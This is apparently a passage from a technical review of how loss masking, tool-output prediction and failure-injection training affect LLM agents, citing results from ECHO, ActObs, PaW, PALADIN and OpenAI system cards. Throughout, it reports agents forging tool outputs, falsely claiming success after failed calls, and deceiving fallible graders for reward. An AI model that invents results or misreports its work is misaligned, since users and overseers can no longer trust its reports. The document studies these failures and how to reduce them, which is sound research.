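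Developers also worry about memorisation when the tool is a database. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) train Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer questions by writing database queries. The agent can run a query, inspect a column or search for stored values before it submits a final query. They argue that an unmasked loss would reward the model for memorising the returned rows, so they exclude those rows from both the loss and the importance ratio.

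In one example from Kakkar and colleagues, the agent searches for the county "alameda" and gets no results, so it looks through the stored values and finds that the database spells it "Alameda". A model that had memorised the training databases could skip that second search and write the correct spelling from memory. It would look efficient in training but learn little about checking an unfamiliar database. The worry is plausible, but Kakkar and colleagues didn't train an unmasked version to test it. Their grader runs the final query against the real database, so the agent can't earn the main reward by putting an invented row in its answer.

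### Tokens the model never sampled

A mask that correctly identifies the model's text can still end up on the wrong tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) traces this to how developers usually write the training loop. The software converts the model's tokens to text, looks for a tool call, runs the tool and adds the result to a list of messages. At the end, it converts the whole conversation back into tokens and trains on those.

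The second conversion doesn't always recover the original tokens, because several token sequences can produce the same text. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, for example, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. If the model sampled "T" and then "he", the trainer may compute the loss on "The", which the model didn't sample. The indicator is still one because the model generated that text, but the gradient is computed for a different token sequence.

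Chat templates add more mismatches. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a framework for training agents, found that Qwen's template can remove an earlier reasoning marker when a new message arrives. *T1* notes that rewriting a tool call can change its whitespace, and that one changed token alters the context for every later token. The importance ratio should be one before the first update, since the model hasn't changed yet. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), another training framework, these mismatches move the ratio away from one and degrade the model if uncorrected.

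Hugging Face warns that the training signal becomes "completely unreliable", which seems exaggerated if the only change is how the same text is split into tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, split about one token in 25 into two pieces without changing the text. On a small Qwen model learning addition, this moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of data did. But when they converted real attempts to text and back, at most 0.08% of tokens changed, about a fiftieth of the share they had split in the experiment.

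They also trained models on maths problems with a tenth of the tokens split. The models trained on the original tokens ended with higher accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero. None of these tasks involved tools, so the experiments don't cover missing reasoning markers or rewritten tool calls, which could change far more of the transcript.

Hugging Face's solution is to never convert decoded text back into tokens. The software keeps a running list of the sampled tokens, reads the text only to find tool calls, and appends the tokens of each tool result as it arrives. It records the mask at the same time, so a forged results block stays marked as the model's own writing. Software that rebuilds the mask from tags afterwards could mistake that block for a real tool result.

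The method requires a chat template that leaves earlier tokens unchanged when a tool result arrives. Hugging Face checked 19 model families and versions and found that 18 met this condition, while Qwen3 needed a one-line fix.

Masking is harder when agents edit their own history. Some coding agents replace dozens of old turns with a short summary when the context fills up, so the model continues from a history that differs from the actual conversation. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last edit as a prompt and giving it a mask of zero. In a long run with regular summaries, that can leave only the last few hundred tokens to train on, out of tens of thousands that the model wrote.

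## The case for training on tool output

Several research teams dispute the assumption behind masking, that a model needs to read tool output but gains nothing from predicting it. When a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests and gets an error, the error shows what the edit did. A model that could predict the error would presumably make better edits. Agent transcripts already contain many thousands of such results, but a loss mask excludes them as training targets.

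Predicting a command's output can require a model to track the effects of earlier commands as well as know the output's usual format. Suppose an agent copies a file into a folder and later lists the folder's contents. To predict the listing, the model has to include the copied file, even though the copy command printed nothing. Training a model to make such predictions may also help it choose better commands, since it uses the same weights for both.

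Training on tool output takes little extra time or memory because the software already runs the model over that output to compute the loss on later tokens. It only has to include more of the resulting probabilities in the loss. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, measured an increase of about 2% in training time and memory.

### Prediction as a separate stage

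Two projects from 2025 trained models to predict tool output in a separate stage. *CWM* (2025) presents Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. Before fine-tuning it, the team trained it on a data mix that included 3 million transcripts of agents fixing bugs. They kept the failed attempts because those still show what the commands do. They trained on both the agent's turns and the environment's, but masked a random half of the observations because the text was repetitive. In the later reinforcement learning stage, they masked all of the environment's tokens.

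In a test on smaller models, adding these transcripts raised the share of real software issues solved from 18.4% to 22.1%. But the transcripts include both the agent's commands and the terminal's output, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from predicting the output.

The team also trained the model on line-by-line records of Python programs running. When prompted, the model can predict a new function's return value by writing out such a record, without running any code. In another example, it writes down predicted outputs for its tests, runs the tests and compares the results. The second use seems safer for an agent, because the agent can use the real result to correct its prediction.

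In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of their own actions. At each step of an expert's run, the model proposes alternatives to the expert's action, and the software executes them and records what happens. For example, an agent booking a flight might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The model learns to predict these results before it learns to imitate the expert.

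With the same number of training steps, this method beat imitation alone for all three models on all eight benchmarks, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. The largest gain was in web shopping and the smallest in answering questions with a search tool. The advantage remained after GRPO on the three benchmarks where the researchers tested this. However, the method needs somewhere to try the extra actions, which could be a problem on a real booking site.

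### Adding a prediction loss to reinforcement learning

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Microsoft Research, that trains on tool output during reinforcement learning rather than in a separate stage. The method uses attempts that the model makes anyway.

Their motivation is that GRPO learns little from failed attempts. They sample 16 attempts at each task and give a reward of one if the final tests pass and zero otherwise. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. With Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded. The failed attempts still contain file listings, error messages and other output that shows what the model's commands did.

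ECHO keeps the GRPO loss on the model's own tokens and adds a second loss on the terminal's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}} = -\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{t \in O'} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss from supervised fine-tuning. $O$ contains all the observation tokens in an attempt, and $O'$ leaves out warnings from the harness. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.05, and the reward doesn't appear in the second term at all. Each attempt therefore goes through the following steps:

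1. The model writes commands, and the harness runs them and adds the real output to the transcript.
2. Tests check the final state of the machine and determine the reward.
3. The software runs the model once over the transcript to get a probability for every token.
4. The model's tokens go into the GRPO loss, and the terminal's tokens go into the prediction loss.
5. A single update lowers the sum of the two losses.

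The harness adds a warning when a command is badly formatted. These warnings follow fixed rules, so the model soon memorises them. Its average loss on them fell from about 5.6 to below 0.05 within 60 training steps, after which it could learn almost nothing more from them. The loss on real terminal output levelled off between 0.05 and 0.10, since filenames, byte counts and error details keep changing.

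Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven weights for the added loss, between 0.001 and 0.2, and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. At 0.1, performance stalled or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into useless attempts whose output was easy to predict. It's more likely that large prediction updates damaged the parameters the model also uses to choose commands than that the model learned to choose commands with predictable output. The added loss doesn't directly reward such choices, because it treats the commands as fixed and only adjusts the predictions of what follows.

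The main comparison trained each model for 500 steps with and without the added loss. TerminalBench-2.0 is a public set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, and the held-out tasks are 100 tasks from the same collection as the training data. The table gives pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, in percent:

| Starting model | TerminalBench, before | TerminalBench, GRPO | TerminalBench, ECHO | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, ECHO |
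|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on expert runs | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 | 63.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 | 60.3 | 65.0 |

In the paper's main result, ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's score on TerminalBench for the two models without expert fine-tuning. The 8B model's score rose from 2.70% to 5.17%, or from 12 successes to 23 in 445 attempts (five per task). The paper reports a standard error of about 1.5 points for each score, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the 8B model's gain of 2.5 points is only slightly larger than that. The 14B model's gain, from 23 successes to 48, is much more convincing.

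The fine-tuned model gained only one success, from 34 to 35. It improved by nearly ten points on the held-out tasks, so the added loss had an effect, but little of it carried over to the harder benchmark. The main text gives a weight of 0.05 for every experiment, but an appendix suggests this model used 0.02.

ECHO taught the models to predict terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, so that the models couldn't do well just by knowing their own habits. The 14B model's loss on terminal output fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks and from 0.39 to 0.31 on a less familiar set of tasks. GRPO alone barely changed either figure.

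They also compared ECHO with expert demonstrations. The fine-tuned model in the table had learned from about 15,000 runs by another model, GLM-4.6, before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B with ECHO, which didn't train on those runs, matched the fine-tuned model's GRPO score on the held-out tasks and closed half the gap on TerminalBench. They suggest that demonstrations teach a model both how terminals behave, which it can also learn by using one, and strategy, which is harder to learn that way.

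The most direct evidence that prediction can improve actions comes from an experiment without rewards. Shrivastava and colleagues took their best 8B model, switched off the GRPO loss, and trained it for up to 100 more steps on terminal output alone. Success rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks and by 10.0 points on a set of Python scripting tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third benchmark. These are the best results reached in each run, so they make the method look somewhat better than it is.

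On the harder tasks, the researchers trained the model only on attempts in which every command was valid, because otherwise it mostly learned to predict the results of its own malformed commands. They suspect that scripting benefited most because its output directly shows what went wrong. A script's error message often identifies the faulty line, whereas a badly configured server may print nothing useful.

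### Unmasking the transcripts before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues, at AWS AI Labs and the University of Maryland, make the change earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. Their method, ActObs, removes the mask from the observations in expert transcripts and then uses ordinary GRPO with the mask in place. The fine-tuning loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda |O|}$$

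where $A$ contains the model's tokens and $O$ the tool's. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the usual masked loss, and setting it to one counts every token equally, which is the default in ActObs. On the ten-token Oslo transcript, the loss is 0.111 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.307 at 0.25 and 0.658 at 1. Dividing by $|A| + \lambda|O|$ keeps the loss an average, so a larger $\lambda$ also reduces the weight on each of the model's own tokens.

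They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on their 50,000 terminal transcripts. Each model then had 135 steps of GRPO on 2,392 separate tasks. The researchers tested every model 16 times on each TerminalBench-2.0 task, which let them measure pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The scores are percentages:

| Loss in fine-tuning | Tested after | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
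|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's tokens only | Fine-tuning | 4.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 24.7 |
| Model's and tool's tokens | Fine-tuning | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Model's tokens only | GRPO | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Model's and tool's tokens | GRPO | 7.2 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

The 4B models were almost equal after fine-tuning, but the one trained on tool output then gained more from GRPO. This could explain why Chen, Shu and colleagues saw no consistent effect of masking in *FireAct*, because they tested their models after fine-tuning and did not use reinforcement learning.

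At 8B, the unmasked model beat the masked model only with repeated attempts, and only after GRPO. On single attempts, it was 1.3 points behind both before and after GRPO. On pass@16, it went from 2.2 points behind to 3.4 points ahead. After GRPO, it succeeded in 156 of 1,424 attempts, compared with 175 for the masked model, but it solved 24 tasks at least once, compared with 21.

Which 8B model is better therefore depends on the use. A developer who can run an agent 16 times and check the results with tests would prefer the unmasked model, while a user who asks once for the weather in Oslo would be better off with the masked one. As the weight $\lambda$ went from zero to one, pass@8 rose from 21.0 to 23.6 and pass@1 fell from 12.3 to 11.0, with intermediate weights giving results in between.

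The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.5 points for the pass@1 scores and 1.2 to 1.4 for the pass@16 scores after GRPO. They cover variation between attempts but not between training runs, and each result appears to come from one run. By these standard errors, the 4B gain is reasonably solid, while the 8B differences are each a little under two standard errors. Unmasking also raised pass@1 after GRPO on 225 code-editing tasks unlike those in training, from 9.7 to 13.9 at 4B and from 12.7 to 14.2 at 8B, which provides some further support.

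Zhang and colleagues also ran ECHO, and gained less from it than Shrivastava and colleagues did. Starting from the masked 8B model, ECHO reached a pass@1 of 9.6, compared with 12.3 for plain GRPO. At 4B, ECHO reached 5.9 and GRPO 5.6. Shrivastava and colleagues also found almost no TerminalBench gain for their fine-tuned model. ECHO may mostly help models that haven't already learned from expert transcripts, although the two teams used different data and trained for different lengths of time.

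### How masking affects prediction

To find out why the same GRPO procedure gave different results, Zhang and colleagues computed two gradients at a series of checkpoints during fine-tuning, one for the loss on the model's tokens and one for the loss on the tool's. They computed both on 256 transcripts the model hadn't trained on.

The cosine similarity of two gradients is one if they point the same way and zero if they are at right angles. The similarity between the gradient for imitating the expert's actions and the gradient for predicting tool output began at 0.83, so at first a step that improved the model's imitation also improved its prediction. The similarity became indistinguishable from noise within the first 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, and from then on training on the expert's actions no longer taught the model to predict their results.

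The researchers also found that by the end of masked training, the gradient for tool output was about 41 times as large as the gradient for actions. In the unmasked run, it stayed at about half the size. The ratio in the masked run was so high partly because the model had fitted the actions well, which shrinks the action gradient.

Masked training also made the model worse at predicting tool output. On 300 other transcripts, it was less accurate at most positions in the text than the original Qwen model was before fine-tuning. The unmasked model was more accurate than the original, and its gains extended beyond the fixed phrase that opens every observation to error messages and shell prompts.

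The gradients don't fully explain why masked training made prediction worse. If two gradients are at right angles, a small step along one should leave the other loss roughly unchanged, so masked training should have stopped improving prediction without harming it. The harm presumably built up over hundreds of steps in ways this approximation ignores.

Lu and colleagues found a similar decline from GRPO alone. In a simulated household, they asked a small model to pick the real result of an action from eight options. It chose correctly 28% of the time before training and 22% afterwards. Shrivastava and colleagues saw almost no change from GRPO in terminal tasks, so the decline may depend on the environment.

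It's less clear whether this decline holds an agent back. The masked 8B model was worse at predicting tool output than the unmasked one, yet it had the better single-attempt score. Zhang and colleagues instead explain the pass@16 results by the variety of commands. After GRPO, the unmasked model spread its probability over more possible commands, mainly in their later parts, where the arguments and file paths are.

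In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine and leave it waiting at a login prompt. The default memory of 128 MB was too small, but nothing on the screen showed this. In its successful attempt, the unmasked model tried a dozen launch commands with different memory and other settings before one with 1,024 MB worked. The masked model didn't try this sequence in any of its attempts. Making the masked model's choices more random at test time didn't close the gap in pass@16, so extra randomness alone doesn't explain the benefit.

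### Pairing actions with the wrong output

If models benefit from learning what actions do, training them on the wrong results shouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues tested this at the 8B scale with two altered versions of their fine-tuning data. They replaced each observation with one from another transcript in the first version, and with production logs that matched the format but were unrelated to the command in the second.

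Shuffling the observations cut pass@1 after fine-tuning from 7.9 to 3.7, and the researchers conclude that correct pairing matters. But the model trained on unrelated logs matched the 7.9 of the model trained on real observations and did slightly better on pass@4. Together, these results show that plausible but wrong output does harm, but they give no sign that correct output helps. The logs may have been harmless because they looked so different from terminal output that the model could learn to ignore them.

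The benefit of ActObs appears after GRPO, but the researchers tested the altered versions only after fine-tuning, so these controls don't directly explain the gains. Shuffling also seems to have changed the text the model reads before its next command. If so, the model practised responding to the wrong results as well as predicting them, and either could have lowered its score. After fine-tuning, the shuffled model showed almost the same extra variety in its commands as the ActObs model, so variety alone can't explain the benefit.

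Lu and colleagues ran a better version of the test, because they kept the altered data in place throughout reinforcement learning. They also added the prediction targets after the action, where they couldn't influence the choice of action. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
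|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| With the real next observation | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| With shuffled observations | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| With random tokens | 69.8 | 60.8 |

Almost all of the gain disappeared when the observations didn't match the actions. The scores are averages over three runs, and those for GRPO alone varied by more than four points between runs, so the small rise from shuffled observations could be noise. The comparison is still good evidence that the models learned from the real consequences of their actions.

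### Limiting the loss on unpredictable text

Some tool output is impossible to predict and useless to learn. A WebShop results page contains product codes such as B07DKGJR74, and Lu and colleagues' model gave one token in that code a probability of about one in a trillion. Cross-entropy loss produces the largest gradients on such unlikely tokens, so much of a model's training can go toward codes that have no bearing on what it should do next.

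Their method, PaW, replaces the cross-entropy loss on each observation token with $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. This changes the size of the push on that token's score from $1 - p$ to $p(1 - p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is. PaW also drops any token with a probability above 0.2, on the grounds that the model has learned it well enough. Applied to the weather service's reply in the Oslo transcript, the two losses give very different pushes:

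| Token | Probability | Push with cross-entropy | Push with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| °C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| light | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| rain | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

PaW limits the prediction loss in two other ways. It applies the loss only to the 75% of steps at which the model was least certain of its action, since routine actions tend to have results that the model can already predict. It also lowers the loss's weight as the model gets better at a task. The weight is one when none of eight attempts succeeds and about 0.25 when six do.

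In tests on ALFWorld and WebShop, adding PaW to GRPO raised the success rates of four Qwen models by 2.4 to 8.8 points. Llama-3.2-3B's success rate on WebShop rose from 4.0% to 62.2%. With GRPO alone, that model had almost never earned a reward there, so it had almost nothing to learn from. This fits Shrivastava and colleagues' argument that tool output is most valuable when successes are rare, though no other model improved nearly as much.

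When Lu and colleagues restored ordinary cross-entropy, the small Qwen model did worse than with GRPO alone, scoring 68.5 on ALFWorld and 57.2 on WebShop. They blame unpredictable tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ECHO improves its models with ordinary cross-entropy. The weight on the cross-entropy loss probably matters too. It reaches 1 in PaW but is 0.05 in ECHO, whose runs could collapse at 0.2. The two methods average their losses differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a much smaller weight might have made cross-entropy work here as well.

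Training with PaW makes a model more confident about tool output, even though the cutoff at 0.2 means PaW never directly trains it to be confident about the next piece. On unseen household tasks, the model's perplexity on the real observations was 1.38, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.72 per token, up from about 0.55 before training. The cutoff may therefore not protect against forged observations, since such a model could write convincing tool output if nothing stopped it. Lu and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues did not count forged observations, so we can't tell from their papers whether any of these models produced them more often. The main results of *CWM* and *Agent Learning via Early Experience* are task scores, which don't measure forgery either.

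### Why the search experiments favoured masking

These gains seem to contradict the experiments with *Search-R1* and *ZEROSEARCH*, in which masking search results improved accuracy, but the methods differ in how the tool's tokens enter the loss. Without the mask, those experiments multiplied the loss on retrieved text by the advantage. ECHO and PaW keep the tool's tokens out of the reward-weighted loss and use a separate loss term to train the model to predict them. ActObs finishes training the model to predict them before reinforcement learning begins.

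In the passage about Britney Spears's birthplace, an unmasked GRPO loss pushes the improbable token "McComb" up by 1.98 after the successful attempt, but would push it down by about 0.5 after a failed one, even if the search engine returned the same passage. ECHO's prediction term would push it up by about 0.05 in both cases, before averaging over tokens.

Training on tool output with a cross-entropy loss teaches the model what the tool tends to return, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A reward-weighted loss does not teach this. It makes text more likely if it happened to appear in good attempts, which is a poor guide to what a search engine will return next time.

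Lu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They added their prediction loss to the training of search agents and evaluated them on the same seven sets of questions. With GRPO, average accuracy rose by 0.9 points for both the 3B and the 7B model. With GIGPO, a related method that also compares individual steps, it rose by 3.0 points for the 3B model and 1.7 points for the 7B model. In the earlier experiments, removing the mask had lowered average accuracy by 1.5 to 8.8 points. The models and training set-ups differ, but we'd expect these opposite effects if the earlier drop came from weighting tool output by the reward.

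The gains on search tasks are also smaller than most of those on shopping, household and terminal tasks, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. This makes sense if the benefit comes from learning what actions do. A search leaves the encyclopedia unchanged, and the passage it returns is mostly a set of facts about the world. A model that learns to predict "McComb" learns where a singer was born. It learns more about its own actions from predicting an error message, which shows what was wrong with its command.

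## The case for training on failed calls and honest reports

Another explanation for invented tool outputs, apart from how the loss is masked, is that developers mostly collect transcripts of successful runs. In these transcripts, nearly every tool call returns something usable and nearly every answer reports the result, so the model sees few examples of what to write when a tool fails. More data of the same kind won't fill that gap, and Xu and colleagues found that extra transcripts from ToolBench, a large public collection of tool-use runs, did not reduce tool hallucination. The proposed remedy is to add failed calls, each followed by an honest report of the failure.

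### One failed lookup, two endings

If the model requests the weather in Oslo and the service returns a record with the status "ok" and an empty temperature field, an honest answer would be "The weather service returned no temperature for Oslo, so I can't tell you how warm it is." The same transcript could instead end with an invented answer, such as "It's 4°C in Oslo with light rain."

The loss mask is also the same for both endings, so a developer who masks every tool result will still train the model to invent temperatures if the data contains the invented ending.

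To estimate the effect of one example, treat the opening of each answer as a single token. Suppose the model gives the invented opening a probability of 0.7 and the honest opening 0.2. Training on the honest answer raises the honest opening's raw score by 0.8 and lowers the invented opening's by 0.7. Training on the invented answer raises the invented opening's score by only 0.3 and lowers the honest opening's by 0.2. Honest examples therefore have the largest effect on models that rarely write honest reports.

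Many developers train only on runs that end in a correct answer, which could make agents more likely to invent tool outputs. If an agent's lookup of the temperature in Oslo fails and it reports the failure, the filter removes the run because it lacks the correct answer. If the agent guesses the temperature correctly, the filter keeps the run. The few failed lookups left in the training data are therefore examples of guessing.

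Reinforcement learning with the same kind of checker has the same bias. Suppose four attempts all receive the empty record. One reports the failure, and the other three state a temperature, one of them correctly. A checker that scores only the final answer gives the lucky guess a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of 1.73 and the honest report gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong guesses. If the checker also receives the tool's status and rewards admitting the failure instead, the honest report gets 1.73 and all three guesses get −0.58.

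### Training on injected failures

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) built a training set of roughly 50,000 transcripts, 80% of which contain failures. The other 20% run cleanly, so that the trained model doesn't lose its ordinary skill with tools. To create the failures, they injected errors into ToolBench transcripts and cut each transcript at the first failed call. GPT-5 then wrote the rest of the run, given the task, the tool descriptions, the transcript so far and the error. Depending on the error, it retried the call, changed the arguments, switched tools, or gave up and explained why.

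The errors fall into seven classes from an earlier catalogue, ToolScan: nonexistent tools, invalid arguments, failed calls, incomplete output, invalid output, faulty reasoning between calls, and repeated errors that the agent handles badly. The class for invalid output is named "output hallucination", which in *PALADIN* means that the tool returned something invalid, not that a model invented a result.

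Only some of the endings teach honest reporting. When a service is overloaded, the recommended action is to wait and retry. When a service refuses access, the recommended action is to stop and report the missing permission, because retrying won't change it. A "Recovery:" tag marks each corrective step, and the training loss gives those steps extra weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

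The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, restricted to tokens that follow a recovery tag.

PALADIN also uses a lookup that involves no training. When a tool fails during use, the system compares the error with a bank of more than 55 example failures and applies the recovery action for the closest match. Vuddanti and colleagues tested the system with and without this lookup, and compared the system with models trained only on successful ToolBench runs.

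They measured recovery and honesty separately, which few studies do. The recovery rate is the share of failures that the agent overcame. Their "catastrophic success rate" is one minus the share of failures after which the agent falsely claimed success. The table gives the false claims directly, so lower is better in the last three columns. All figures are percentages of failures:

| Model | Recovered, success-only training | Recovered, PALADIN without lookup | Recovered, full PALADIN | False success, success-only training | False success, PALADIN without lookup | False success, full PALADIN |
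|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 | 31.6 | 34.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 5.4 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 | 34.5 | 42.6 | 19.3 |

The full system does well on both measures. Without the lookup, though, three of the four models trained on failures claimed false success more often than their success-only counterparts, and the fourth did so only one point less often. The same training raised the recovery rate by 28 to 40 points for three of the four models. So it seems to have taught most of these models to recover from failures, but not to report them more honestly.

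Training only on successful runs also worked better than the argument for failed calls would predict. Before any of this training, the four models falsely claimed success after 39.8% to 82.4% of failures, and afterward the range was 19.2% to 34.5%. Perhaps the original rates were so high because the models struggled with ToolBench's format and announced results without making a proper call.

One of the paper's ablations does suggest that endings matter. Agents trained on injected failures without GPT-5's continuations tended to retry once and then falsely claimed success more often. Vuddanti and colleagues attribute this to the missing endings but give no figures.

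The exact numbers may not be reliable. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools in the evaluation and graded the results. For Gemma, the recovered failures and the false successes add up to 107% of all failures, so either the grader counted some runs as both or the two rates have different denominators. The paper also claims that the method generalises to unseen errors, but most of its scores for these errors are identical to its main benchmark scores.

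Some of the source material could even teach a model that describing a check is as good as running one. In one entry in the recovery dictionary, the assistant recommends synchronising the system clock and checking for blocked addresses, but doesn't name a tool that could do either. The next turn, labelled as tool output, reports that the clock is synchronised and nothing is blocked.

### Learning to repair a call

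Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, train models to diagnose a failed call before trying again, which they call structured reflection. To make an example, they take a correct transcript and break one call by putting it in the wrong order, repeating it needlessly, choosing the wrong tool or corrupting the arguments. The original call serves as the correction. A language model writes an error message that a tool might return, then compares the two calls and writes a short diagnosis, which human annotators edit.

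They trained on about 5,000 of these examples with a variant of GRPO. The reward compares the model's diagnosis, its tool calls and its final message with a reference. The calls must match exactly, but the diagnosis and message only need to be similar in meaning.

On about 1,000 test cases, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 0.7% of broken calls on its first try before training and 4.7% afterwards. The share it repaired at least once in five tries rose from 6.8% to 26.4%. Qwen3-4B rose from 10.6% to 19.5% on the same measure. The models also improved on ordinary conversations with several tool calls, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 16.25% to 20.75%.

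Training helps considerably with repairing calls. Su and colleagues compared it with prompting Llama to reflect. With five tries, the prompt raised the repair rate from 6.8% to 12.6%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 16.9% and reinforcement learning to 26.4%.

None of these scores measures honest reporting, and the training is unlikely to reward it. Every example has a correct repair, and the reward deducts points if the model makes no call, so a truthful statement that the service is down would score badly. Penalizing the lack of a call is sensible when the agent caused the error, as it did in all of these examples, but a real service can be down for an hour, during which no corrected call would work.

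The reward might also encourage models to invent tool outputs. It scores the diagnosis, the call and the final message as parts of one completion, and the formula doesn't check whether a tool ran between the call and the message. When the reference contains a final message, a model could be rewarded for guessing it. Gurram found finished models doing something similar, writing a request and its answer in the same output. The references often have no final message, so this may matter little in practice.

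*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also builds training around failures, but these are the agent's own mistakes, made with tools that work properly. In a simulated shop, for example, the agent might select the wrong version of a product or fail to cancel an order. One language model looks for patterns in the agent's failed attempts, and another writes new tasks that target them. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 66.4% to 74.9%.

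SENTINEL writes each new task from a sequence of tool calls that has already run successfully, so these tasks all have solutions. An agent that truthfully says it can't finish gets no credit for completing the task. This is a good way to teach competence, but it gives the agent no practice at recognising when a task is impossible.

### Rewarding admissions of failure

OpenAI has trained a model on tasks that have no solution. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's earlier reasoning models invented information when a browsing tool was unreliable. OpenAI suggests that reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour, because a model that tricks a fallible grader gets a high reward.

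To counter this, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it. Some coding tasks lacked network access or necessary hardware. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return error codes, or removed something essential from the request, such as an image the user was asking about.

Breaking a tool on purpose makes an agent's reports of failure easier to grade. If an agent reports that a search failed, a grader normally can't tell whether the search engine was down or the agent gave up too soon. If the developer has disabled the search engine, the grader knows the report is correct.

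OpenAI compared the new model with o3, its previous reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of responses that a grader classified as deceptive:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87 | 9 |

These are large drops, and the broken-tool test is very similar to the failed weather lookup. But the two models differ in many ways besides this training, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to it. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable questions, the share of cases where the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%.

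The improvement was also smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI ran a monitor over the models' reasoning in conversations representative of real traffic, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's, a reduction of just over half. The reduction on the broken-tool test was more than four-fifths. The monitor covers many kinds of deception, and most of those conversations probably didn't involve a failed tool.

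OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress. In one test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. It also misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often. The tenfold ratio doesn't show how common the problem was, since it could mean 50% against 5% or 1% against 0.1%.

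The Astra card describes changes throughout training, from the selection of pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning, and doesn't attribute the improvement to any one of them. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the share flagged for lower-severity misbehaviour fell from 19.5% to 13.6%. Those flags cover many faults, including overclaiming success. As with GPT-5, the improvement is smaller on realistic work than on tests designed to provoke dishonesty.

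OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty after the model has responded. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a version of GPT-5 that writes a "confession" after its response, listing the instructions it should have followed and how well it did so. A reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. One test makes an impossible request for a script that takes essentially no time to run. Such a confession could disclose an invented temperature, but the user would already have received the wrong answer.

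### Prompts and error signals

OpenAI's products include an instruction that discourages deception, but the company left it out when it tested Astra for deception. OpenAI evidently sees a use for prompts as well as training. If a prompt can prevent most of the deception, the case for special training data is weaker.

Sethi and colleagues provide good evidence that the prompt affects how often models invent outputs, since their main comparisons hold the model fixed. Under a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a value or a reason for withholding one in 10.2% of cases. The rate was 14.1% under the deployment-style prompt, which includes an instruction to base the answer on the tool's output, and 24.7% under the prompt that comes with CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. They examined nine such frameworks, and none of the prompts included instructions for what to do when a tool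 fails.

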